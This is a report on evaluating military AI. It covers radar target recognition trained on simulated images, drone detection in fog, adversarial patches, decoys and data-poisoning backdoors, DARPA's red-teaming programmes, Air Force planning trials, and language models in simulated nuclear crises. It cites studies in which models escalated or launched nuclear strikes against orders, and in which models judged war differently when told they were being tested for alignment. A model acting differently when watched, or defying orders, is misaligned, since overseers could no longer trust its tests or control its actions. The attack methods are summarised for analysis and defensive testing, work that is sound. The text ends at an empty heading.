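Simulation lets an army model a vehicle that its radars have never recorded. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues trained classifiers entirely on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles. The team, from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry, used one 3D model from the internet for each vehicle and did not adjust it to match the real one. Their simulator produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes. The classifiers scored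 86 per cent on real MSTAR images, compared with about 99 per cent for networks trained on real images.

Seemingly minor choices in the simulation had a large effect. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and classifiers trained on simulations with perfectly flat ground scored only 79 per cent. Those trained with rough ground scored 82 to 86 per cent, depending on the kind of roughness. Training on a mix of nine kinds of ground raised the score to 87 per cent without anyone having to know which kind was right, which is encouraging for an army that doesn't know where it will fight.

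The choice of simulator also affected the scores. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), the same group used identical 3D models in two simulators. Classifiers trained on images from one simulator scored 81 per cent, those trained on images from the other scored 86 per cent, and a combination reached 88 per cent. The combined system mistook a fifth of the T-72s for T-62s, a similar tank.

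The gap between 87 and 99 per cent may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training on simulated images. Networks trained on real images can learn to recognise the field in MSTAR's images, but the French team's classifiers could not, because the team varied the simulated background at random. However, the team has refined its method over several years using the same MSTAR test images, which tends to inflate scores. It reports similar results from a blind trial with different targets and a different radar, which is reassuring, but gives no figures.

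Such results can be fragile, as experiments on SAMPLE show. Researchers who trained models on its simulated images reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on its real ones, but accuracy dropped to 66 per cent when Camus and his team tried a slightly less favourable set-up.

### Fog, snow and cloud

Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a drone detector on clear colour video from Anti-UAV300, a set of paired colour and infrared clips. They then added artificial fog at ten strengths to the test videos. Recall fell from 92 per cent in clear air to 38 per cent at the third strength. They also measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall, precision and how closely the detector's boxes fit the drones.

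| Fog in the test video | Trained on clear video | Trained on clear and foggy video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Third strength | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Tenth strength | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Training the detector with fog more than doubled its score in moderate fog and modestly lowered it in clear air, but the detector still performed poorly in the thickest fog. Most of the original detector's drop in score came in light to moderate fog, so a maker who tested only in clear air and thick fog would not learn where the detector stops being useful.

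The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where the drones usually were. With evenly spread fog, the detector trained on clear video scored 0.11 at the tenth strength instead of 0.02, though its performance still fell fastest at the start. The method also doesn't use real distances, so nobody can convert the ten strengths into metres of visibility.

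Fog mainly caused the detector to miss drones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found the same in computer-generated scenes with matching clear and bad-weather versions. Snow and fog increased misses the most, while the share of detections that were false hardly changed. Rain did moderate harm. An operator watching the detector's output can't easily tell a missed drone from an empty sky.

### Do newer and larger models cope better?

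*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. Some models had trained on such imagery and others on ordinary photographs. The researchers left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output and then degraded the test pictures at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84 per cent on clean pictures. At the middle level of severity, it fell to 66 per cent with motion blur, 34 per cent with cloud and 15 per cent with sensor noise.

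Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, since no model can identify ground hidden by cloud. Confidence is a fairer test, because a good model should become less sure as the picture gets worse. Nearly all the models became overconfident instead, as the experimental Air Force program did when its sensor and viewing angle changed. On two sets of colour pictures, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 2 percentage points when the pictures were clean. At the middle level of cloud, it averaged 44 points for models trained on satellite or aerial imagery and 25 for those trained on photographs. Discarding the least confident answers did not reliably remove the errors. One correction method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

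A buyer also can't safely choose a model by its score on clean pictures. Lehmann and colleagues found that the models' calibration ranking on clean pictures had almost no relation to their ranking at the middle level of cloud. However, none of the models were trained on degraded pictures for this experiment, and the fog results suggest that such training could help.

Pretraining on radar images substantially improves accuracy under some kinds of shift. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SARATR-X scored 89 per cent on a new frequency band, while a network of the same design without radar pretraining scored 71. On a new polarisation, the scores were 85 and 67 per cent. The advantage shrank to about 4 points when the scene changed. Shaya found that SARATR-X was even better than ConvNeXt at using the background, scoring 79 per cent against 73 on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out. Both models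 scored 99 per cent on the full images, so this difference was not visible in the standard test.

Moving a model from photographs to radar is harder. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) applied DINOv3, a Meta model trained on 1.7 billion images, to the radar pictures in UNICORNv2. With only a simple classifier added, it correctly identified 27 per cent of vehicles among ten types. Adapting it using optical pictures of the same types raised this to 33 per cent. When cars, sport utility vehicles, pickups and vans were counted as one type, the adaptation raised accuracy from 41 to 52 per cent. A change in base rates also contributed to the low scores, as saloon cars made up 80 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures.

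Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have not yet solved these problems in radar. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 of them in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* and found that those specialised in radar had no clear advantage over those trained on a mixture of satellite and aerial data. They attribute this mainly to the shortage of public labelled radar images. Their review combines scores from different papers, so it could miss a modest advantage. *RemoteShield* (2026) found that models became substantially less reliable on ordinary satellite and aerial imagery when the images were degraded or the questions reworded, and proposed training them on matched clean and altered examples. *RS-HyRe-R1* (2026) outperformed rival models on unfamiliar data sets, but its mean average precision for finding objects was only 0.24.

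None of the radar experiments by Shaya, Liu, Hirsch and their colleagues included the largest commercial models that accept images, which may do better.

### What the results can say about a secret system

Proxy data is better for finding out which changes hurt than how much they would hurt a particular military system. The ranking of changes in the ATRNet-STAR tests held across ten networks with quite different designs, and there are physical reasons to expect it elsewhere, since a new viewing angle changes both the echoes and the shadow. The size of the drop is less stable. On the same change of scene, ConvNeXt scored 16.5 per cent in Liu and colleagues' test and 22.8 per cent in Shaya's, and SARATR-X beat it in the first test but lost to it in the second. If two laboratories can differ this much with the same data and network, outsiders can't apply either one's percentage to a secret product.

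A military system could do better than these networks, because it may have trained on many more scenes and angles and may combine radar with video or follow a vehicle over time. It could also do worse, because its targets, unlike the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, may be close together or deliberately hidden.

Most of these radar tests also leave out much of the military task, because they don't require the network to find the vehicle. The network receives a small image that already contains a vehicle and has to identify it. A deployed system must first find the vehicle in a much larger image that is almost entirely background, so accuracy on the small images doesn't measure the system's recall, false-alarm rate or precision.

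Researchers could test public models better with little extra work. Shaya recommends reporting accuracy with only the background and with only the vehicle, which takes two extra training runs per experiment, and stating the gap between training and test angles. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call for an open robustness benchmark for defence AI between 2027 and 2029.

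## Experiments with deliberate deception

Fog and unfamiliar ground cause accidental errors, but an opponent can look for the change that does the most harm, and often needs no access to the software to make it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that printed patterns can hide a vehicle from detection software in simulated or edited pictures, though the effect has been less consistent outdoors. Simpler tricks need less preparation. In one American trial, a cardboard box was enough to evade detection.

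### Ways to deceive a system without breaking into it

A decoy is an object built to look like a target. It causes false alarms and may draw fire away from real targets, while camouflage keeps real targets from being detected. Both can fool people as well as software, though a decoy meant for radar or a thermal camera has to imitate the target's echo or heat pattern in addition to its shape.

Crafted patterns are designed to fool software. A computer repeatedly adjusts the colours of a design to make a model less confident that a vehicle is there. The result, called an adversarial patch when it covers a limited area, often looks like a meaningless jumble to a person. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, warned that a sticker might stop software from noticing an object or make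 it classify a tank as a school bus.

An opponent can also interfere with the sensor. Jamming obscures the signal with noise, while spoofing supplies a false one, such as a navigation signal that gives a drone the wrong position. Operators can usually tell that something is wrong when a signal disappears, but a convincing false signal may give them no warning.

Data poisoning differs from all of these because it damages the model before anyone uses it. The attacker plants or alters some of the examples the model learns from. The National Academies single out backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as a certain mark on a vehicle. The model works normally until the trigger appears. The labels on the poisoned examples can all be correct, in which case checking them won't expose the attack. Ordinary tests won't expose it either unless the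 test pictures include the trigger, and the Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

### What decides whether a laboratory attack would work in the field

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how each change of colour affects its output. In a black-box attack, he can only submit pictures and observe the answers. An enemy who can't even submit pictures has to design the pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

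Attackers without access to a military detector may still be able to deceive it by testing camouflage on a similar model, since makers often build products on general models that anyone can download, and armies capture each other's drones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports physical camouflage that deceived more than one detector. It illustrates the result with typical cases, which show that camouflage can work across detectors but not how often it does.

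The pattern also has to survive being printed and photographed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses aerial pictures in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, a decal 2 metres wide spans only about 36 pixels. If its design is 256 dots wide, the camera blends about seven dots into each pixel along every row, and the fine detail disappears. From twice the height, the same camera would record the decal about 18 pixels wide. Printing loses information too, because printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can.

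Viewing angle can matter even more. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares camouflage patterns on cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows a detector's score, out of 100, for a plain car and for cars with two earlier patterns, FCA and ACTIVE.

| Camera's angle above the horizontal | Plain car | FCA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6 | 93.4 | 65.2 |
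| 30° | 96.2 | 39.8 | 19.3 |
| 45° | 85.4 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 45.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

FCA hardly worked at ground level but hid the car almost completely from camera angles of 45° and above. The detector also did badly on the plain car at 60°, presumably because it had learned mostly from pictures taken near the ground, so the patterns were most effective where it was already weak. This could be a concern for drones, which usually look down at their targets, though a detector trained on overhead pictures might hold up better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* also found that most earlier patterns lost much of their effect when the camera faced the vehicle's side from a low angle.

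### Tests with printed patterns

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested their patterns outdoors. They had full access to the detector, a YOLOv3 model they had fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. They either laid a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof or placed three strips, each 3.2 metres long, around the car.

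In edited pictures the strips worked best, cutting the detector's objectness score (its confidence that an object is present) by an average of 86 per cent. In the physical test the roof sheet worked better, reducing the score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute this to the sheet staying consistently visible. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably make them stronger.

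A crafted pattern can greatly lower a detector's score for a real car seen from the air. But the attackers had every advantage, and the detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. A lower score also results in a missed car only if it falls below the detection threshold. The reversal between the two arrangements is a reason to distrust attack rankings based only on edited pictures.

Shrestha and colleagues used stricter controls and obtained a much less impressive result. They designed roof decals against two models and tested them in simulation on thirteen model set-ups, most of which the decals had not been designed for. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could produce. One set of decals used only those printable colours, and another used an idealised digital range.

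They also compared every decal with a control of the same size, since putting any large object on a roof changes how the car looks. Against the four detectors, neither set of decals beat the control by more than 2.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent success came from simply having something on the roof. Restricting the colours strengthened the attack against some models and weakened it against others.

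The team detected no effect when it photographed printed decals. However, the test was small and could only rule out success rates above 13.3 per cent, roughly what twenty-odd independent trials without a success would establish. The success rate in simulation was 12.1 per cent, so the physical result is consistent both with a decal that does nothing and with one that works as well as it did in simulation.

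Other "physical" tests are further from battlefield conditions. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected images onto 3D-printed model vehicles 18 centimetres long and photographed them with a phone. The camouflage hid some of the vehicles, but the researchers took too few pictures to produce a reliable accuracy score. Anyone reading a claim that a pattern "works in the real world" should find out how large the vehicle was, how far away the camera was and whether a plain sheet of the same size would have hidden it as well.

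### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a much cheaper attack in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats his account. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing sensors and robots to help infantry squads detect people approaching them. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system so that engineers could train it. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA turned the exercise into a game, which any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected.

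All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. These methods worked because the system had learned to recognise what a walking person looks like, and none of the five matched that appearance.

The Marines needed no access to the model's code, though six days of helping to train it had given them a good idea of its training data. Their eight approaches were not independent trials, since some Marines worked in pairs and all faced the same machine on the same day. If they had been independent, the system's failure rate against such tricks would be at least 69 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The account gives no score for people walking normally on day seven, so nobody can calculate how much the tricks reduced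 detection.

The anecdote shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common such failures are or whether a newer system would share them. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was not indicative of what AI could do in 2023, and vision models have improved a great deal since. The story remains useful as an example of test design. Giving ordinary soldiers a day to beat a system takes few resources, and they may try things that the engineers would never have put in a test plan.

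### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deception. When DARPA (2019) announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), it criticised existing defences for protecting only against the specific attacks their designers had in mind. GARD was meant to explain why models are vulnerable and to produce defences against broad classes of attack.

According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme's public products include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which has tools for attacking and defending models; and APRICOT, a collection of pictures for studying printed patches in real settings. The page gives no figures for how much more robust any model became. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art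 defences and passed some to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

GARD produced useful tools for other researchers, but judging by the National Academies' findings, defences were still vulnerable to new attacks in 2023, which was the problem GARD had set out to solve. The Academies also considered the standard benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating attacks on systems in military use.

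DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete military systems. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks are largely unknown. The agency is assembling a red team, which plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

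According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The team must consider effects on several sensors at once and may combine physical objects with hacking and electronic warfare. It will also test poisoned training data. Each exercise lasts at least a week. The programme excludes large language models and the development of defences.

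The four levels of access are the most valuable part of this design. Keeping models secret is a strong defence if attacks succeed only with full access, but it offers little protection against attacks that succeed at every level. Outsiders may never learn the results, because SABER is classified Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

The work is at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. Lockheed Martin won one worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029*. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red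 Teaming* describes four months of planning and nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, followed by similar exercises with drones. If the work started in February 2026, the ground exercises would run into early 2027.

### Crafted patterns or cheap decoys?

Researchers disagree about how much crafted patterns matter, and the field evidence is mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite an experiment by Du and colleagues, who put patches on and around cars and found that the attack carried over to overhead pictures. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches, found the attack substantially harder than earlier work implied and concluded that the threat might be smaller. Woo and Lee's result supports the view that crafted patterns matter. The null result from Shrestha's team is only weak evidence that they matter less, given the size of the test.

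A printed pattern costs little, and the enemy needs only one that works, but he must find it without seeing the target system's output, and it has to keep working after the next software update. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes patterned clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones, notes that people easily spot earlier patterns of this kind. That helps the defender if an analyst reviews the raw video, since he may well notice a garish vehicle, but an analyst who sees only what the software has flagged won't see a vehicle it missed.

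Decoys and ordinary camouflage avoid most of the attacker's difficulties. They require no knowledge of the model, an army can test them with its own cameras, and a good one may also fool the human reviewer. But a convincing decoy takes materials and transport. The National Academies treat camouflage and concealment by an enemy who has not broken into any network as a separate scenario for the Air Force to study. They also warn that ordinary hacking may be a bigger danger than any attack designed specifically for AI.

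On present evidence, simple deception deserves more of a tester's time than crafted patterns. The Marines defeated a system outright with things they found or improvised, while specialists with full access to a model get mixed results from printed patterns. This could change if SABER shows that patterns work against systems whose details the attacker doesn't know. Patterns still deserve some testing, because one that worked could be put on every vehicle in an army for the price of printing.

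### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled deceptive examples to the training data. It can work well against the kinds of attack included, but the National Academies found that performance on ordinary inputs often falls as robustness rises, and that nobody understands the trade-off well even on benchmark data. Similarly, in the fog experiments, training the drone detector on foggy video lowered its score in clear air. Too much adversarial training may also let an enemy who can query the finished model work out which attacks its makers prepared for.

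Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a limited region of a picture can alter the model's answer. They have tended to be slower and less accurate on ordinary pictures, though the Academies cite newer network designs that reduce both problems. The guarantee doesn't cover a pattern larger than the region the designers assumed.

Using several sensors makes deception harder, since paint that fools a camera does not change a radar echo. The benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' results. Suppose that two sensors make independent errors, and that each finds 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of other objects.

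| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Report if both sensors detect a target | 81% | 0.04% |
| Report if either sensor detects a target | 99% | about 4% |

If both sensors must agree before the system identifies a launcher, a decoy has to fool both, but a real launcher can escape by hiding from one. If a detection by either sensor is enough, hiding is harder but decoys work more easily. A commander therefore has to decide whether it would be worse to attack a decoy or miss a real launcher, and an enemy who learns the rule can choose between decoys and hiding accordingly. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, which matter most on a small, cheap drone.

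Anomaly detection flags inputs unlike the training data for a person to check. When deception is rare, most of the alarms can be false. If 10 pictures in 10,000 contain a deception, and the detector catches all 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the rest, analysts will have about 510 alarms to check, 98 per cent of them false. The detector may also miss a decoy that closely resembles a real target.

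The National Academies also suggest "battle reserve" models, which an armed force would presumably keep out of use until a war so that the enemy couldn't practise against them. Holding a model back also leaves its owner without any record of how it performs in use. Human review remains the usual last resort, but the Academies found that the effect of such attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

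## Trials of language models in planning and command

Planning problems have no agreed correct answers, unlike the task of identifying launchers in pictures. Commanders often have several reasonable options, and nobody can be sure how the ones they rejected would have turned out. Trials of planning software therefore depend on somebody's judgement of what makes a plan good, which makes their results harder to interpret than recall or precision.

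### How planning software fails

Variation in a language model's answers to the same request is hard to eliminate. Richard, Frase and colleagues' August 2026 review, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cites experiments in which answers varied substantially even under settings that users expected to produce identical text.

Errors can also accumulate when an agent works in steps, because each step starts from the result of the one before. If a plan takes 13 steps and an agent gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, the whole plan will be right only 67 per cent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and a later step sometimes repairs an earlier one, but an agent can still do very well on every step and produce poor plans.

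The operating conditions are also different. Fog may never affect a language model used for planning, but its plans may get much worse when the wording of a request, the deadline, the data sources or the contents of its memory from earlier work change.

### The DASH exercises

Few public figures exist on planning software. Some come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas that compare military crews with software from several companies. The Air Force has not said which tools used language models, though its officers' remarks suggest that some did.

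| Round | Task | Crews alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permissible | No figures | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes than crews |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up fuller plans across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

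In DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. Developers first watched crews match weapons to targets unaided, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the U.S. Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). The final demonstrations compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

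Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave reporters the speeds in the table. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. That figure counts every plan, including some that the general admitted were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said, for example, that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss a mistake like that, because the weapon would suit the target on a clear day.

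The official release was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both it and the general could be right if the crews' plans were also flawed, but the Air Force published no error rate for the crews. The release also reported that one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Because the higher figure assumes a fault corrected after the event, a new set of problems would be a better test, as it might expose other faults.

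DASH-3 included harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and crews from Canada and Britain took part. Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the 97 and 48 per cent figures and states that the organisers observed no hallucinations (false statements invented by the software).

The comparison that produced the 49-point gap favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, said in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that he had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour and worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing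 material beforehand, and people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it.

The company with the best tool had prepared the material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance or the data changed. A score on the untouched briefing would have shown how brittle the tool was, but the Air Force didn't give one. It also gave no scores for the other tools, so the published comparison is between the best tool and the crews' overall result.

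Neither Henley nor Ohlund explained how the Air Force scored viability. We don't know who the judges were, what standard they applied, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how many they assessed. If the best tool produced 29 viable plans out of 30, for example, its true failure rate could be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

It is also unclear whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2. The DASH-3 simulation didn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes weather as a key focus of the round, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. An announced airfield closure tests whether a planner can work around a delay, but not whether the software accounts for cloud that can block an infrared sensor.

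Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. A later round, in July 2026, looks like a better test of brittleness. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, and problems with no perfect answer. Competing tools ran through one government-owned interface, and researchers compared runs with and without the tools. Her account gives no viability or error rates.

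### Speed, options and human checking

These tools could be useful even if some of their plans are poor, because a crew that has time for only three options may miss a better one. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. Software can work through far more of these combinations than people can, without losing details from the briefing. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical before she took part in DASH-3, came to regard the output as a good starting point, though she described some of it as "about 80% solutions".

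People can then throw out the bad plans, but checking takes time. An officer who spends 96 seconds on each of ten plans uses up the 16 minutes, though the crew still ends up with ten checked plans instead of three. But two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and one person spending ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions so that people could check only the top few, and testers would need to find out how good the ranking is.

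Checking plans also takes skill. Fewer than half of the plans that the DASH-3 crews wrote themselves were viable, and the same crews would have had to spot the faults in the software's plans. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but the published results don't measure how well the crews spotted faults or whether they relied on the software too much.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the service should start with narrow uses, where operators have a good intuition of what the result should look like. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what DASH-3 seemed to promise. In DASH-2's narrower task the software was only as accurate as people, and its large lead in quality appeared on problems the crews didn't know well.

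### From an exercise to a war

CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* recommends "uplift studies", which compare the same task with and without AI. The main strength of DASH-2 and the July 2026 round is that they made this comparison. Without it, a company's demonstration can show that software produces plans quickly, but not whether a crew does better with it.

Exercises are also good at exposing faults. A planner that ignores cloud cover in an exercise in Las Vegas will probably ignore it in a war unless somebody fixes it. But if software doesn't hallucinate during one short event with carefully prepared data, that is only weak evidence of how it will perform over months of use with late and contradictory reports. The published accounts of DASH don't mention an opponent who tried to mislead the software. Nobody carried out the plans, so "viable" means that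 a plan looked workable to the judges, who could have been wrong about the enemy.

The bias in DASH-3 could favor either the software or the human crews. Experienced staff working on their own networks might have beaten the software, while exhausted staff in the third week of a campaign might have done worse than the crews did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers outside government can test commercial models in simulated crises as often as they like. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two early experiments. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that all five models they tested tended to escalate. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that 12 newer models sometimes took catastrophic actions, including launching nuclear strikes against orders.

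Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose a move without seeing the other's. The models saw descriptions of the possible moves but not the scores Payne gave them, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450.

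Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most when games had a deadline. In games without one, its median peak move was 175, a level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak move was 900, it won six of eight, and it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it seem passive. Its opponents made the same mistake, and Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its written reasoning just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack.

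As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the change. There were also few games, and GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war only because the simulation randomly made its chosen move more severe. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any of the 21 games, which is harder to attribute to chance.

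*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a much more tightly controlled experiment. Chupilkin asked 20 models from 13 developers how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all recent when the paper came out in September. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged each scenario ten times as written and ten times with an opening sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

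The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on the judgements of 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. The change was mainly because the chance of success counted for less, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian harm.

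The facts of the war were the same in both versions, so this kind of brittleness has no equivalent in a radar classifier. A test team that announces its purpose may record behaviour that the model won't repeat in a headquarters. However, Chupilkin used one unusually direct sentence, and a plain notice of an Army evaluation might have a smaller effect. He also cautions that the result doesn't show that any model was deceptive.

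Both experiments differ greatly from staff work because the models had no colleagues and no real data. Payne's three models are also now out of date. Military judgement in a broader sense has been studied even less. CSIS searched for benchmark studies of language models and found that only about 2 per cent concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended Rivera's simulation to legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

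*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) came closer to real conditions by asking models about the Middle East conflict as it unfolded. The researchers restricted the models to information available at each moment so they couldn't look up the outcome. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors. If that holds for military products, a planning tool's estimate of fuel deliveries deserves more trust than its prediction of what an enemy government will do. The conflict was still going on when the researchers published, so they couldn't settle every question.

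### Why agents are harder to test

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing testing methods could fulfil such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and argued that AI agents weaken all eight.

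| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It invents new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| Its connections to other systems stay fixed | It gains tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early variation spreads through later steps, and memory can carry over between trials |
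| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes while the software stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events develop |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Its helpers exchange free text that no tester wrote |
| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast for a person to follow |

The problem is inferring from tests how a system will perform in use. Richard and colleagues explain this through the assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument linking the two. An agent may legitimately pass every test, but the argument fails if the agent used in the headquarters has different tools, sources and memories from the one tested.

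They inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any military system, but some of the research they cite supports them. In one experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of a malicious user's requests when attacked separately, but the user got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining them. This was a deliberate attack, not a planning exercise, but it shows that testing models separately can understate the risk of using them together.

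Richard and colleagues conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable in command. They think narrower claims are possible as the methods mature. Testers could show that an agent is fit for one role under stated conditions, that its intermediate steps are sound, that software blocks certain actions, and how much its results vary from run to run. Classified programmes may already do some of this.

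### Testing a planning agent

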